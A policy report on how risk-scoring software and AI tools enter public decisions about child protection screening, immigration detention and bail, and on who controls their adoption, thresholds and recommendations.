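# Who controls the use of AI when officials adopt it over the people they decide about

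## What is at stake when the official has AI and the person does not?

Many decisions that change a person's life are made by a single official. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, a caseworker decides whether to look into a family, and an immigration officer decides whether to detain someone. The law usually gives these officials discretion to choose among several lawful decisions. Public agencies have given many of them software to help them decide. Most often it supplies a risk score, a number that predicts how likely a person is to have a particular recorded outcome, such as rearrest or a child's removal from home. More recently it includes AI models that draft the official's records. The people whose liberty, income, family or services depend on these decisions seldom choose the software or have anything comparable.

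Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a software-generated score to help decide which calls to its child protection hotline lead to an investigation. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the software as a support for professional judgment, not a replacement for it.

### From the call to the decision

Suppose a neighbour phones about a family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, because the youngest seems neglected. Once the neighbour has chosen to report, state law determines whether staff must investigate. They must if the allegation is of abuse or severe neglect. Otherwise, they may either investigate the referral ("screen in") or close it ("screen out"). These discretionary cases made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the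 Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

A call screener checks the details with the caller and against official data, and adds anyone else who belongs to the household. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the screener then runs the tool, which uses the county's linked records to estimate, for each child, the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past referrals and about 800 recorded features. They chose the outcome to predict and which years of the county's past behaviour to train it on.

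They also chose how to show the result. The software converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers five percent of the children in the developers' test data. A 20 therefore means that a child's estimate ranks in the top twentieth, not that removal is likely. Fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights organisation.

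The three children come from a hypothetical in that audit. The five-year-old who is the subject of the call scores 5, and the other two score 10 and 18. The screener sees none of these numbers. The software takes the highest score in the household, and because that score is at least 18 and a child under 16 lives there, the screen shows the words "high-risk protocol" and sets the decision to screen in by default. If the county had chosen to display the alleged victim's score instead, the screener would have seen a 5 and no default, because the default to screen out applies only when every child is at least seven.

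The screener's team supervisor can override the tool's recommendation. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed its automatic recommendation to investigate, called a screen-in, in 61 percent of the cases that had one. When staff follow it, an investigator visits the family but never sees the score.

### Discretion at the front line

The standard account of why such officials have discretion comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Lipsky defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or sanctions. The expanded thirtieth anniversary edition, published by the Russell Sage Foundation, lists teachers, police officers, social workers and judges among them.

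Officials have discretion partly because nobody can write instructions for every case. Legislatures set goals in broad terms, and somebody has to decide what those terms mean in each case. "Neglect", for example, can cover anything from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, as the Associated Press noted in an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The other reason is a shortage of staff. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives the example of a tax office, which would need far more people than it has to check every return in full. Officials with too many cases and unclear standards fall back on routines and rules of thumb, which in Lipsky's phrase "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

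Before 2016, screeners at the Allegheny hotline made more than 80 decisions a day between them. They had access to years of records on each family but no time to make sense of them. By the county's analysis, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Different screeners also decided differently, so how the county responded to a report of neglect depended in practice on the habits of whoever picked up the phone. The risk levels are estimates, so these decisions count as mistakes only if the estimates can be trusted.

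### Discretion in the software

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue that computers change who holds this freedom. Their best example is the Dutch student grant office. Its officials once had wide leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s, the official formally responsible for a decision in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

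Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage of this history a screen-level bureaucracy and the last stage a system-level bureaucracy. In the last stage, they argue, discretion passes to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link. For example, the grant office's designers had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Their choice affected every student who claimed travel expenses, though nobody had exercised discretion over any particular student.

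The claim covers only large "decision factories" that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. A law with an if/then structure is easy to code, but one that lists interests for an official to weigh is not, and child protection law is mostly of the second kind. Allegheny's hotline is somewhere near the screen-level stage. The software makes recommendations, but staff overrode 39 percent of its automatic screen-ins, so they were not simply approving them. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) reviews a long dispute over whether information technology curtails or enables frontline discretion and finds evidence for both, depending on the task. It argues that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution. That is close to what happened with the three children's scores, where the screener still made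 the decision but other people decided what the screener would see.

### Four decisions inside one "deployment"

Deploying a tool involves at least four decisions, and different people make them, though people often speak of it as a single decision.

Adoption is the decision to use a tool at all. In Allegheny County, the county's leaders made that decision. They invited proposals in 2014, with support from a private foundation, and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Adoption also includes deciding when the tool enters the process. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) reports that the project chose to score families when someone called the hotline about them. Scoring at a child's birth would have included families nobody had reported. An official can also adopt a tool alone, by opening a general AI model at work.

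Someone must then set the score thresholds at which the advice changes and decide what the advice is. County leaders, not the model, wrote the rule that 18 means "screen in", and they have changed the protocols several times, partly in response to frontline staff and to their own data.

The screener and the team supervisor decide whether to use or override the tool in a particular case, and whoever adopted the tool usually decides whether to withdraw it. Illinois dropped a predictive model for child welfare, and California abandoned a proposal for one after spending $195,273 on developing the concept.

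People often talk past one another because they confuse these decisions. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Allegheny's tool flagged a larger share of Black children than of white children for "mandatory" investigation, county officials answered that social workers can always override it. That is true, but it concerns how the tool is used in a case, and the researchers had asked about the thresholds and the score. The same confusion can leave nobody answerable, but Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that when this happens, the cause is how people designed the institution and the technology, not something inherent in AI.

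### What the tool hands over

Tools also differ in what they give the official. A prediction is only an estimate, so the Allegheny screener who sees only a score of 15 gets no advice about what to do. A recommendation is an action, such as "screen in" or "release", and it always adds a policy choice to the prediction, because somebody had to decide how much risk justifies the action. In a fully automated decision, no official takes part unless the person objects. Dutch speeding fines have worked this way since the 1990s, from roadside camera to letter, and in 2014 software alone made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions. AI models also draft records, such as case notes and police reports, which the official reads and signs. The record may contain no score or advice, but later officials will take their facts from it.

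When AI gives officials predictions, recommendations or drafts, much depends on how carefully they check them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, divides it into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the tool didn't prompt them. On the hotline, an error of commission would be opening an investigation only because of a mistaken "high-risk" label, and an error of omission would be closing a worrying call because its score was low. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool whatever its merits.

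Automation bias may not be the norm. Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services and found that deference to the tool was rare, although two of the four sites were not yet using theirs routinely, and people may not notice their own deference. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are harder to embellish than interview answers, and found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores, disregarded middling ones and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. Both studies concern tools much simpler than the AI models of 2026, and an official may well treat a fluent paragraph differently from a number.

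### What the family can see

The official's side has the AI tool, the data and the legal authority, while the person being decided about often does not know that a tool was used.

In Allegheny, when the Associated Press investigated in 2022, neither families nor their attorneys could learn the scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents there, recalled that when a judge demanded a family's score, the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, gave another reason: parents who saw their scores might stop seeking services they need. But Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, planned to share scores, and a manager there called it "unethical" not to.

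New York City is more secretive. Since 2018, its child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has scored open investigations for the chance that a child will suffer severe harm, and senior specialists review the cases that score highest. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reported that the agency does not tell families, their attorneys or its own caseworkers when the algorithm flags a case. A flag can lead to more interviews with relatives and teachers, and parents may never learn that the algorithm prompted them. According to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a sharply critical article, the agency had six algorithms by August 2026, and the annual disclosures required by city law still gave no detailed account of the training data or of how caseworkers use the results.

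So the agency has more of the knowledge than the individual official does. Secrecy may not equally harm everyone the agency decides about, since a parent who wants an investigation to end and a child who needs one may have opposite interests.

### Reasons to expect benefit and harm

The case for the tools begins with the faults of officials who work without them. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped to develop the Allegheny tool, told LAist that a decision to investigate should not depend on "the randomness of which worker" takes the call. Software can search in seconds records that a screener could not read in a day. The head of the Dutch grant office once looked out of the window and refused a student who had arrived by car, which software cannot do. CBS News reported on two Pittsburgh boys, aged seven and four, who died in a fire after neighbours had repeatedly complained to the county and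 no caseworker had checked. Mark Cherna, then the county's director of human services, thought a score might have made a difference. It might have, though a person could already have recognised the repeated calls as a warning.

Critics first object to what the score measures. The county's web page describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the outcome in the training data is removal from home, which caseworkers and judges decide. If they removed children too readily from some families in the past, the model will rate similar families as dangerous, and the resulting investigations can lead to more removals for it to learn from. County databases also hold much more information about people who use public clinics and benefits than about people with private insurance, as Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, concedes. The ACLU's auditors found that the household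 rule put 33 percent of Black households under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20 percent of other households. DHS replies that racial gaps in investigations narrowed after adoption. Parents can never change some of the facts that raise a score.

Much of the disagreement is about why officials differ. A common score removes an injustice when two screeners reach different decisions because one is tired or prejudiced, but it throws information away when they differ because one asked the caller a better question. Schmitz and Bryson, following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that uniform software threatens this. Uniformity also spreads mistakes. For more than two years, a technical fault in the Allegheny tool sometimes gave screeners wrong scores, too high for some children and too low for others.

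## Who decides that a tool will be used?

Allegheny County's leaders adopted their screening tool openly, after inviting proposals. Many tools come into use less formally. A vendor may add AI to software that an agency already has, or an official may start using a chatbot without telling anyone. How a tool is introduced largely determines who gets a chance to reject it.

### When the law requires a tool

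Officials have the least freedom to refuse a tool when a legislature requires it by law. Kentucky's House Bill 463, passed in 2011, requires judges to consider a defendant's risk score when deciding on release before trial. A judge there can disagree with a score but cannot decide without considering one.

Only the legislature can drop a tool established by law, unless a court strikes the law down. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system, breached the European Convention on Human Rights. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) describes SyRI as a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Campaign groups had sued the state, so the challenge came from outside the agencies that used the system.

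Most pressure from above to adopt AI is not legally binding. The UK government's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan said the public sector should "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) used 17 interviews about services for children with special educational needs to examine what happened to such ambitions in local councils. Councils are free to decline, but they are short of money, and central government presents AI as a way to cope with the shortage.

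### When an agency's leaders decide

More often an agency chooses for itself. To learn how, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, identified 19 US state, county and city agencies that were considering AI tools, using them or had stopped. They wrote to leaders at all 19. Four replied and three took part. The researchers interviewed 16 people: six directors or managers, six staff who built or analysed tools, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. They favoured senior staff because they wanted to study the people with power over the decision. Contacts at the agencies picked the interviewees, so the sample may leave out stronger critics.

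Among these people, individual leaders had the power to stop a tool. One agency built a tool for frontline workers but never deployed it because a director objected. The director had once faced a child services case as a teenage parent from a minority group, and assumed that the algorithm would not have helped. The leader who told the story thought the director was wrong and that the score would have been extremely low. This is a rare case in which an affected person's experience stopped a tool, and it did so because that person had since come to run the agency.

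Lawyers also had some influence. They advised several agencies against building a tool because its scores might become evidence in a lawsuit against the agency. But leaders could choose not to consult them. One leader reported trying to "stay away from the attorneys", who in the leader's view weighed only the risks and never the benefit to a family.

Frontline workers could not stop a tool from being adopted, and they were mostly involved late. Leaders and developers spoke of having to "convince" them, and attributed their doubts to a poor understanding of the technology or fear of losing their jobs. The frontline workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed gave another reason. Somebody has to enter the consistent data a model needs, and they resented being told that this only meant pushing a button. At another agency, a researcher had raised the same problem before a launch. The obvious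 remedy was to fill in the fields automatically, but the developers could not do this because they did not control the data-entry system.

Frontline workers wanted a say in what a tool would predict and whether staff could depart from it, but others had already settled both by the time workers tried it out. One worker described colleagues running a pilot without really judging the tool, perhaps because they feared insulting the developers, had no time, or did not know what feedback the developers wanted. An agency can still count such a pilot as consultation.

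Two frontline workers are too few to show how common this is, but Dutch evidence points the same way. Dankloff and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners, nearly all in social security, and found that developers made most of the decisions at most stages, including those that required subject expertise. The eventual users often lacked the technical skill to judge a system's limits, and citizens were absent throughout. The interviewees were managers, advisers and developers, so this was an admission by insiders.

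Most of the agency staff in the US study also had little or no contact with the communities they served when they planned a tool. One agency took advice from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Staff elsewhere liked the idea but did not know whom to invite, how to pay them, or how to hold meetings that working parents could attend. One developer attributed the lack of contact to agencies building tools to meet their own targets, and said colleagues were tired of hearing this. A later section discusses whether consultation gives affected people any real power.

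### When the agency buys

Most public bodies do not build their own AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and five of the cities could not have developed a tool themselves. For a large purchase, a city usually publishes a request for proposals, scores the vendors' answers and negotiates a contract. In some cities the elected council must then approve the contract, and somebody can refuse at each of these steps.

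Cities acquire many AI tools without going through these steps. Staff can buy anything under a set price with a city payment card, and many AI tools are free or cost less than the limit. Companies and foundations also donate tools, as when Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without reopening the terms.

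AI tools can be risky even when they are cheap or free. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way to obtain consent and could have passed residents' information to its vendor. A procurement director explained the price limit as a way to sort purchases by risk, but this assumes that expensive projects are the dangerous ones.

Whether anyone notices a new tool depends on the city. One of the seven cities sends everything that involves a vendor, including gifts, through a central review. In another, an IT director said the city had little way to see what departments bought below the limit, and departments such as the police did not have to consult IT. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside the formal process. They base this on what employees told them, mainly in larger cities, not on a count of purchases. If they are even roughly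 right, the usual proposals for reform would have less effect, because they add questions and contract terms to a process that most of the tools never go through.

A city can also end up with AI it did not buy. City employees told Kawakami and colleagues that vendors added AI features to existing products through software updates, without informing the city or the people using them. One interviewee had taken on the job of finding out where AI was already running in the city's departments. To refuse at that point, a city has to switch the feature off, which some vendors would not allow. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. It is harder to drop the office software that the whole administration depends on.

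### What staff can demand of a vendor

A city can ask a lot of a vendor before signing a contract. All seven cities had standard contract terms for technology, covering matters such as data security and the city's ownership of data. Some had added questions about AI from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that publishes a vendor fact sheet and a template agreement. On the fact sheet, vendors report what data they trained the system on and how well it performed in tests. The agreement requires the vendor to plan for failures and lets the government audit the system. A city can also negotiate over who pays if somebody sues it for bias.

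Vendors often cited intellectual property and refused to fill in the fact sheet or to break down accuracy by demographic group. Some would not say whether they would use the city's data to train their models. In a case from Kawakami and colleagues, a council member noticed that a tool for scoring road conditions kept sending repair money to some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor answered that the information was proprietary.

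Several things weaken a city's bargaining position. If a city sets strict terms, the vendor can sell to someone else. Cities usually have to sign a contract before they can use the system, so they learn about its faults when they are already paying for it. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Staff also do not always know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers. A privacy specialist explained that even a frank reply may not help if nobody in the city can tell whether the reported accuracy is good enough. British councils are no better placed. A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues described them as "sort of at the mercy of vendors".

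In the clearest case of a successful refusal, the city's own policy required an AI review. The vendor told the reviewer that basic performance figures were proprietary, the policy did not accept that answer, and the reviewer cancelled the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Giving reviewers a written veto is probably more effective than giving them more questions to ask.

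### When an official decides alone

Officials can ignore a tool their agency provides, or use one it never provided. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individuals' decisions to use AI, by which they mean using a tool voluntarily and consistently in one's work. They distinguish this from an organisation's decision to buy a tool, and from how far a person follows its output after consulting it. They interviewed 16 people in the United States: six from medicine, four from journalism, two from law and four from public health and welfare. Some were practitioners and others researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

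The study found four influences on whether a person uses an AI tool. The first is the person's background, above all confidence in their own expertise. The second is what they believe about the tool, including fears that it invents facts and that nobody can inspect its reasoning. The third is what might happen to them if they use it, such as a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or extra work. One interviewee from law said that judges may avoid AI because a bad decision could become a "political liability" if they later run for office. The fourth is the effect on others.

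The people decided about appear only within that last influence, which also includes the decision-maker's own employer. The researchers interviewed nobody in their position, so the influence reflects only how the decision-maker imagines the effect on them. How much they are considered also depends on the task. When discussing searching and analysing records, interviewees from medicine put the patient above everything else. For welfare caseworkers, the same part of the analysis concerns whether the agency can afford to maintain a complex tool. When discussing writing for particular communities, interviewees from public health thought much more about the readers. One interviewee had asked a model for an analogy about vaccines that would suit Black and African American communities, and got one about bulletproof vests.

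A study with four participants from public health and welfare cannot rank these motives for officials in general. It does suggest that an official deciding to use AI can weigh the risks to themselves quite carefully while considering the affected person only out of sympathy.

### How many officials use chatbots without approval

The most direct figure on unapproved use comes from a survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and governments. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 percent of professionals across all industries. People may well under-report breaking a rule, so the true share could be higher.

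Larger surveys measure something close to this. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. In the seven EU countries, 65 percent of respondents used it at work, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 55 and 36 percent in the UK, and 70 and 32 percent in the United States.

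Those gaps don't measure the rate of unapproved use, because an employer may allow chatbots without having formally adopted any, and a worker may not know what the employer has adopted. The respondents also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, whose members probably take up new software more readily than the average caseworker. Most respondents worked in education or health. Workers in social welfare and housing, whose jobs are closer to those of the officials in this report, used generative AI less than any other profession, at 49 percent. In the UK, the gap in that field was also narrower, with 54 percent using some form of AI and 43 percent saying their organisation had adopted it.

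Other surveys are consistent with this. In September 2025 the consultancy KPMG (2025) reported that 22 percent of Canadian public bodies had adopted AI, and that half of the public servants who used it relied on publicly available tools. The NZ Herald reported that in a survey of 900 members by the Public Service Association, a New Zealand union, 94 percent said their use of AI was their own idea rather than part of a required process.

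Judges are unusual because many of them decide for themselves whether to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 replies. Of those who replied, just over 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. They preferred AI built into legal research services they already knew, such as Westlaw, to general chatbots, and they used it mostly for research. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, so those with strong views on AI may be over-represented.

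### The rules, and whether they reach anyone

Agencies have mostly responded with rules about data. The UK government's 2024 guidance told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal information into public AI tools, and the frameworks that replaced it also stress data protection. Council staff are not civil servants, but data protection law binds them too. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that some council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting in internal case notes. One described growing traffic to ChatGPT from a council, with more than a thousand users a month. These were reports about colleagues, and the traffic figure does not show how many visits involved case notes. But the Dutch city of Eindhoven reported a data leak after employees uploaded personal data to public AI tools (Westhoeve 2026, *AI in the Workplace*), and people whose details are uploaded this way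 have no chance to object.

Some agencies block AI tools. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency blocks ChatGPT, but its acting director used it for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exception (Bloomberg Law, *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks*, 2026). Butler argues that bans make AI use harder to see and that agencies should offer approved tools instead. Thomson Reuters sells such tools, but the argument is still plausible because free tools are available immediately and official purchases take months.

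Each federal judge sets the AI rule for their own chambers, the judge's small staff of clerks and assistants. Jaitley and colleagues found that about a third of judges permit or encourage AI, 20 percent prohibit it, 18 percent discourage it without a formal ban, and 24 percent have no official policy. So whether chambers use AI to research a case can depend on which judge receives it.

Many officials have never heard of the existing rules. The UK's Generative AI Framework had been out for more than a year when Esnaashari and colleagues ran their survey, but only 8 percent of UK respondents knew of it. Frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as other staff but knew less about the guidelines. In the New Zealand survey, 58 percent had not been told what to keep out of public chatbots, and only 12 percent of those using AI had received any training in it.

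### Are frontline officials in control?

Frontline officials seem to decide how chatbots are used in government. Lipsky's account of the front line is consistent with this, and Esnaashari and colleagues describe adoption as led mostly by workers. But workers use chatbots mainly for emails, documents and reports, and in every profession they use them least for direct work with the public. Their control is therefore largely over how they do their paperwork, not over what AI does in government as a whole. It still matters, because later decisions draw on those records.

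They have much less say over the tools that score people. Allegheny's call screeners did not choose the score they use, and New York's caseworkers do not learn when the algorithm has flagged a family. They can often override such a tool, but only one case at a time, and each override makes extra work for them. They cannot remove the tool, correct what it predicts or stop entering the data it needs.

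Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, none of them public officials, about AI systems that their workplaces had already deployed. Physicians kept the final say and treated the software as an assistant. Bankers had to explain loan refusals to customers when an automated system had made the decision. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers still answer for outcomes they no longer decide. A call screener whose screen defaults to "screen in" has less control than the physicians and more than the bankers, because the screener can overrule the default but needs a team supervisor to do it.

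How much control an official has also depends on rank. A federal judge can ban chatbots from chambers or use them daily, and the clerks must accept the choice. A caseworker who dislikes the agency's risk score can complain, ignore it where the rules allow, or consult it only as a formality. A caseworker who prefers an unapproved chatbot can use it only until someone notices, and will find it awkward to explain that use if the family challenges the decision.

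## Who decides what the tool recommends?

The people who decide what a tool recommends also decide how much risk justifies an action. This gives them a good deal of power over the outcome, even where staff can override the tool. Allegheny County answered its critics by pointing out that its staff can always do so.

Agencies usually introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed officials' decisions. In two American cases, immigration detention and bail in Kentucky, the recommendations changed after officials already had the scores. In the detention case, headquarters rewrote the recommendations repeatedly.

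### A tool meant to reduce detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport and decides whether to hold them while their cases proceed. Congress requires it to detain some of them. For many others, the law lets ICE choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release under conditions.

In 2012 ICE's parent department began using a Risk Classification Assessment to guide that choice. The Obama administration wanted to reserve detention for people who posed a real risk. ICE's budget documents set the goal to "focus costly detention space on criminal and priority aliens" (quoted in Koulish 2018, *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*). *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo 2019) describes the tool as a "nudge", meant to steer officers away from harsh decisions while leaving them free to make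 them. Congress worked against this goal by requiring ICE, in its 2016 appropriations act, to maintain at least 34,000 detention beds.

The software combines government records with the officer's interview notes. It adds up points for danger to the public, based on criminal history, and for risk of flight, based at first on factors such as length of residence, family and a stable address. It converts each total to low, medium or high. A set of rules then turns each combination into one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with a bond amount, release, or leave the decision to a team supervisor. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a team supervisor makes the final decision.

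Headquarters could change nearly every part of the tool, including the factors, the points for each, the severity assigned to every offence, the score at which "low" becomes "medium", and the recommendation for each combination. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, counted 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016.

Designing a tool to give no recommendation is also a choice. The tool asked officers to identify people with "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnant women, torture victims and people with serious mental illness, and administration officials had said that it would not recommend detaining them. The tool recommended release only for those who scored low on both risks, and left the decision on most of the others to a team supervisor. ICE detained 12,321 of the 21,674 vulnerable people whom the law did not require it to hold.

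### How the options disappeared

In November 2014 President Obama announced that immigration enforcement would concentrate on "felons, not families", and on recent arrivals. ICE put the new priorities into the software in February 2015. The date of entry replaced most of the evidence about family and community, so anyone who had arrived after 1 January 2014 could no longer score as a low flight risk. The update thus treated recent arrival, a reason to arrest someone first, as evidence that they were likely to abscond. It was more lenient about minor traffic offences, such as driving without a licence, which it removed from the danger score.

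The same update stopped the tool from recommending bond. Hausman (2020) analysed ICE's records of 20,433 decisions in New York City in *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement written for the New York Civil Liberties Union's side of a court case. The tool recommended bond in 1,947 of 9,248 cases up to 13 February 2015, and in none of the 11,185 after that. The share of people whom the office detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015. The office handled half as many people in 2015, under the new priorities, so part of the rise may come from a change in whom it arrested. People detained without bond could still ask an immigration judge to release them, but they had to wait in detention for weeks or months.

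On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the release recommendation too. The software could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a team supervisor, and the same update cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports ICE's claim that the tool could still advise on bond, but the New York records up to September 2019 contain no such advice.

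Officers kept their formal power to depart from the tool's recommendations. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compares decisions made shortly before the June software change with those made shortly after. Releases, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Politics and the mix of people arrested were also shifting that year, but if they shifted gradually, a sudden drop in June must have come from the software change.

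Before the change in June 2017, officers overrode the tool's release advice well over half the time and its detention advice almost never. Judges in criminal courts override detention advice much more often. After the change, officers overrode detention advice only slightly more than before, although the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Officers could still order release against the advice, but team supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

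Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of the new flight-risk scoring, because ICE made both changes in the same update. In the New York records for 2014, the tool rated 331 people low on both risks. It recommended release for 234 of them, and ICE released 179. In 2018 it rated 163 people low on both risks and recommended release for none. It recommended detention for only 19 and left the other 144 to a team supervisor, but ICE detained 158 of the 163. Most of these people therefore stayed in detention although the tool had not recommended it. ICE may have detained them because officers no longer had a release recommendation to point to, or because the department had told officers in February 2017 to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's risk.

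### Officers who rewrote the advice

Officers contributed to some of these changes. They had to type in a reason whenever they disagreed with the tool, which gave ICE a running count of their disagreements.

Koulish and Calvo studied this dissent in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that it fell as the tool changed. Under a version in use around the 2012 election, officers dissented in 33 percent of the cases the tool rated low for danger and 18 percent of those it rated high. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, they dissented in 20 percent of the low-rated cases and 2 percent of the high-rated ones.

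Koulish and Calvo call this a punitive bias. Dissent moved with politics, which any extra knowledge officers had about these people would not explain. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. In the weeks around that date, officers dissented from about 26 percent of low-danger ratings. They dissented from 43.5 percent on the Tuesday and 53.1 percent on the Wednesday. The effect was short-lived, but the software had not changed, and the people in custody are very unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days.

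Headquarters treated staff dissent as a fault in the tool. In January 2014 it sent its field offices a memo announcing changes that would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making. It intended a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new version gave criminal records more weight, so fewer people scored low for danger. Koulish and Evans found that the designers used the rate of officer dissent as a core measure of the tool's quality. This is a strange way to judge a tool meant to change what officers do, because the tool scores best when it changes nothing. The measure also ignores whether the detained person disagrees.

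The events of 2017 may fit the same pattern. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) found that officers in New York overrode the tool's advice about people rated low for danger about 15 percent of the time in February and almost 40 percent in May. Overrides dropped in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers "trained" the algorithm by dissenting. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the department's orders of February 2017 could have caused both the overrides and the update. The 2014 memo is better evidence of influence from below, because it states its purpose.

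Once headquarters counts the overrides and adjusts the scoring to reduce them, they also affect people whom those officers will never meet.

### A policy change inside an update

Hausman describes the 2017 update as a policy decision that ICE carried out by changing its software, and argues that the agency should make such changes openly. ICE did not announce the update, which a Reuters investigation reported the following year. In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested records about the tool, and it sued in December after hearing almost nothing.

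In July 2025 the department acted more directly, through a memo quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Issues Memo Eliminating Bond Hearings for Undocumented Immigrants*. The memo's new legal position is that ICE must detain people the department classes as "applicants for admission", may release them only on parole (a narrow form of temporary permission), and need not give them a bond hearing before an immigration judge. For everyone it covers, the memo removes the discretion that the tool was built to guide.

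This policy is harsher than anything in the software, but lawyers could read it and challenge it, whereas they had to find out what the software settings were before they could challenge them. By September 2026 hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy, and the Supreme Court may soon decide the question (Villagran 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*).

### Kentucky adds advice to scores that judges already had

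Evidence from Kentucky comes closer to isolating the effect of a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout, the state used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. The checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A court employee phoned the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money for release.

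House Bill 463, which required judges to consider the score, took effect on 8 June 2011. It also recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. To depart from the recommendation, a judge only had to give the court employee a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

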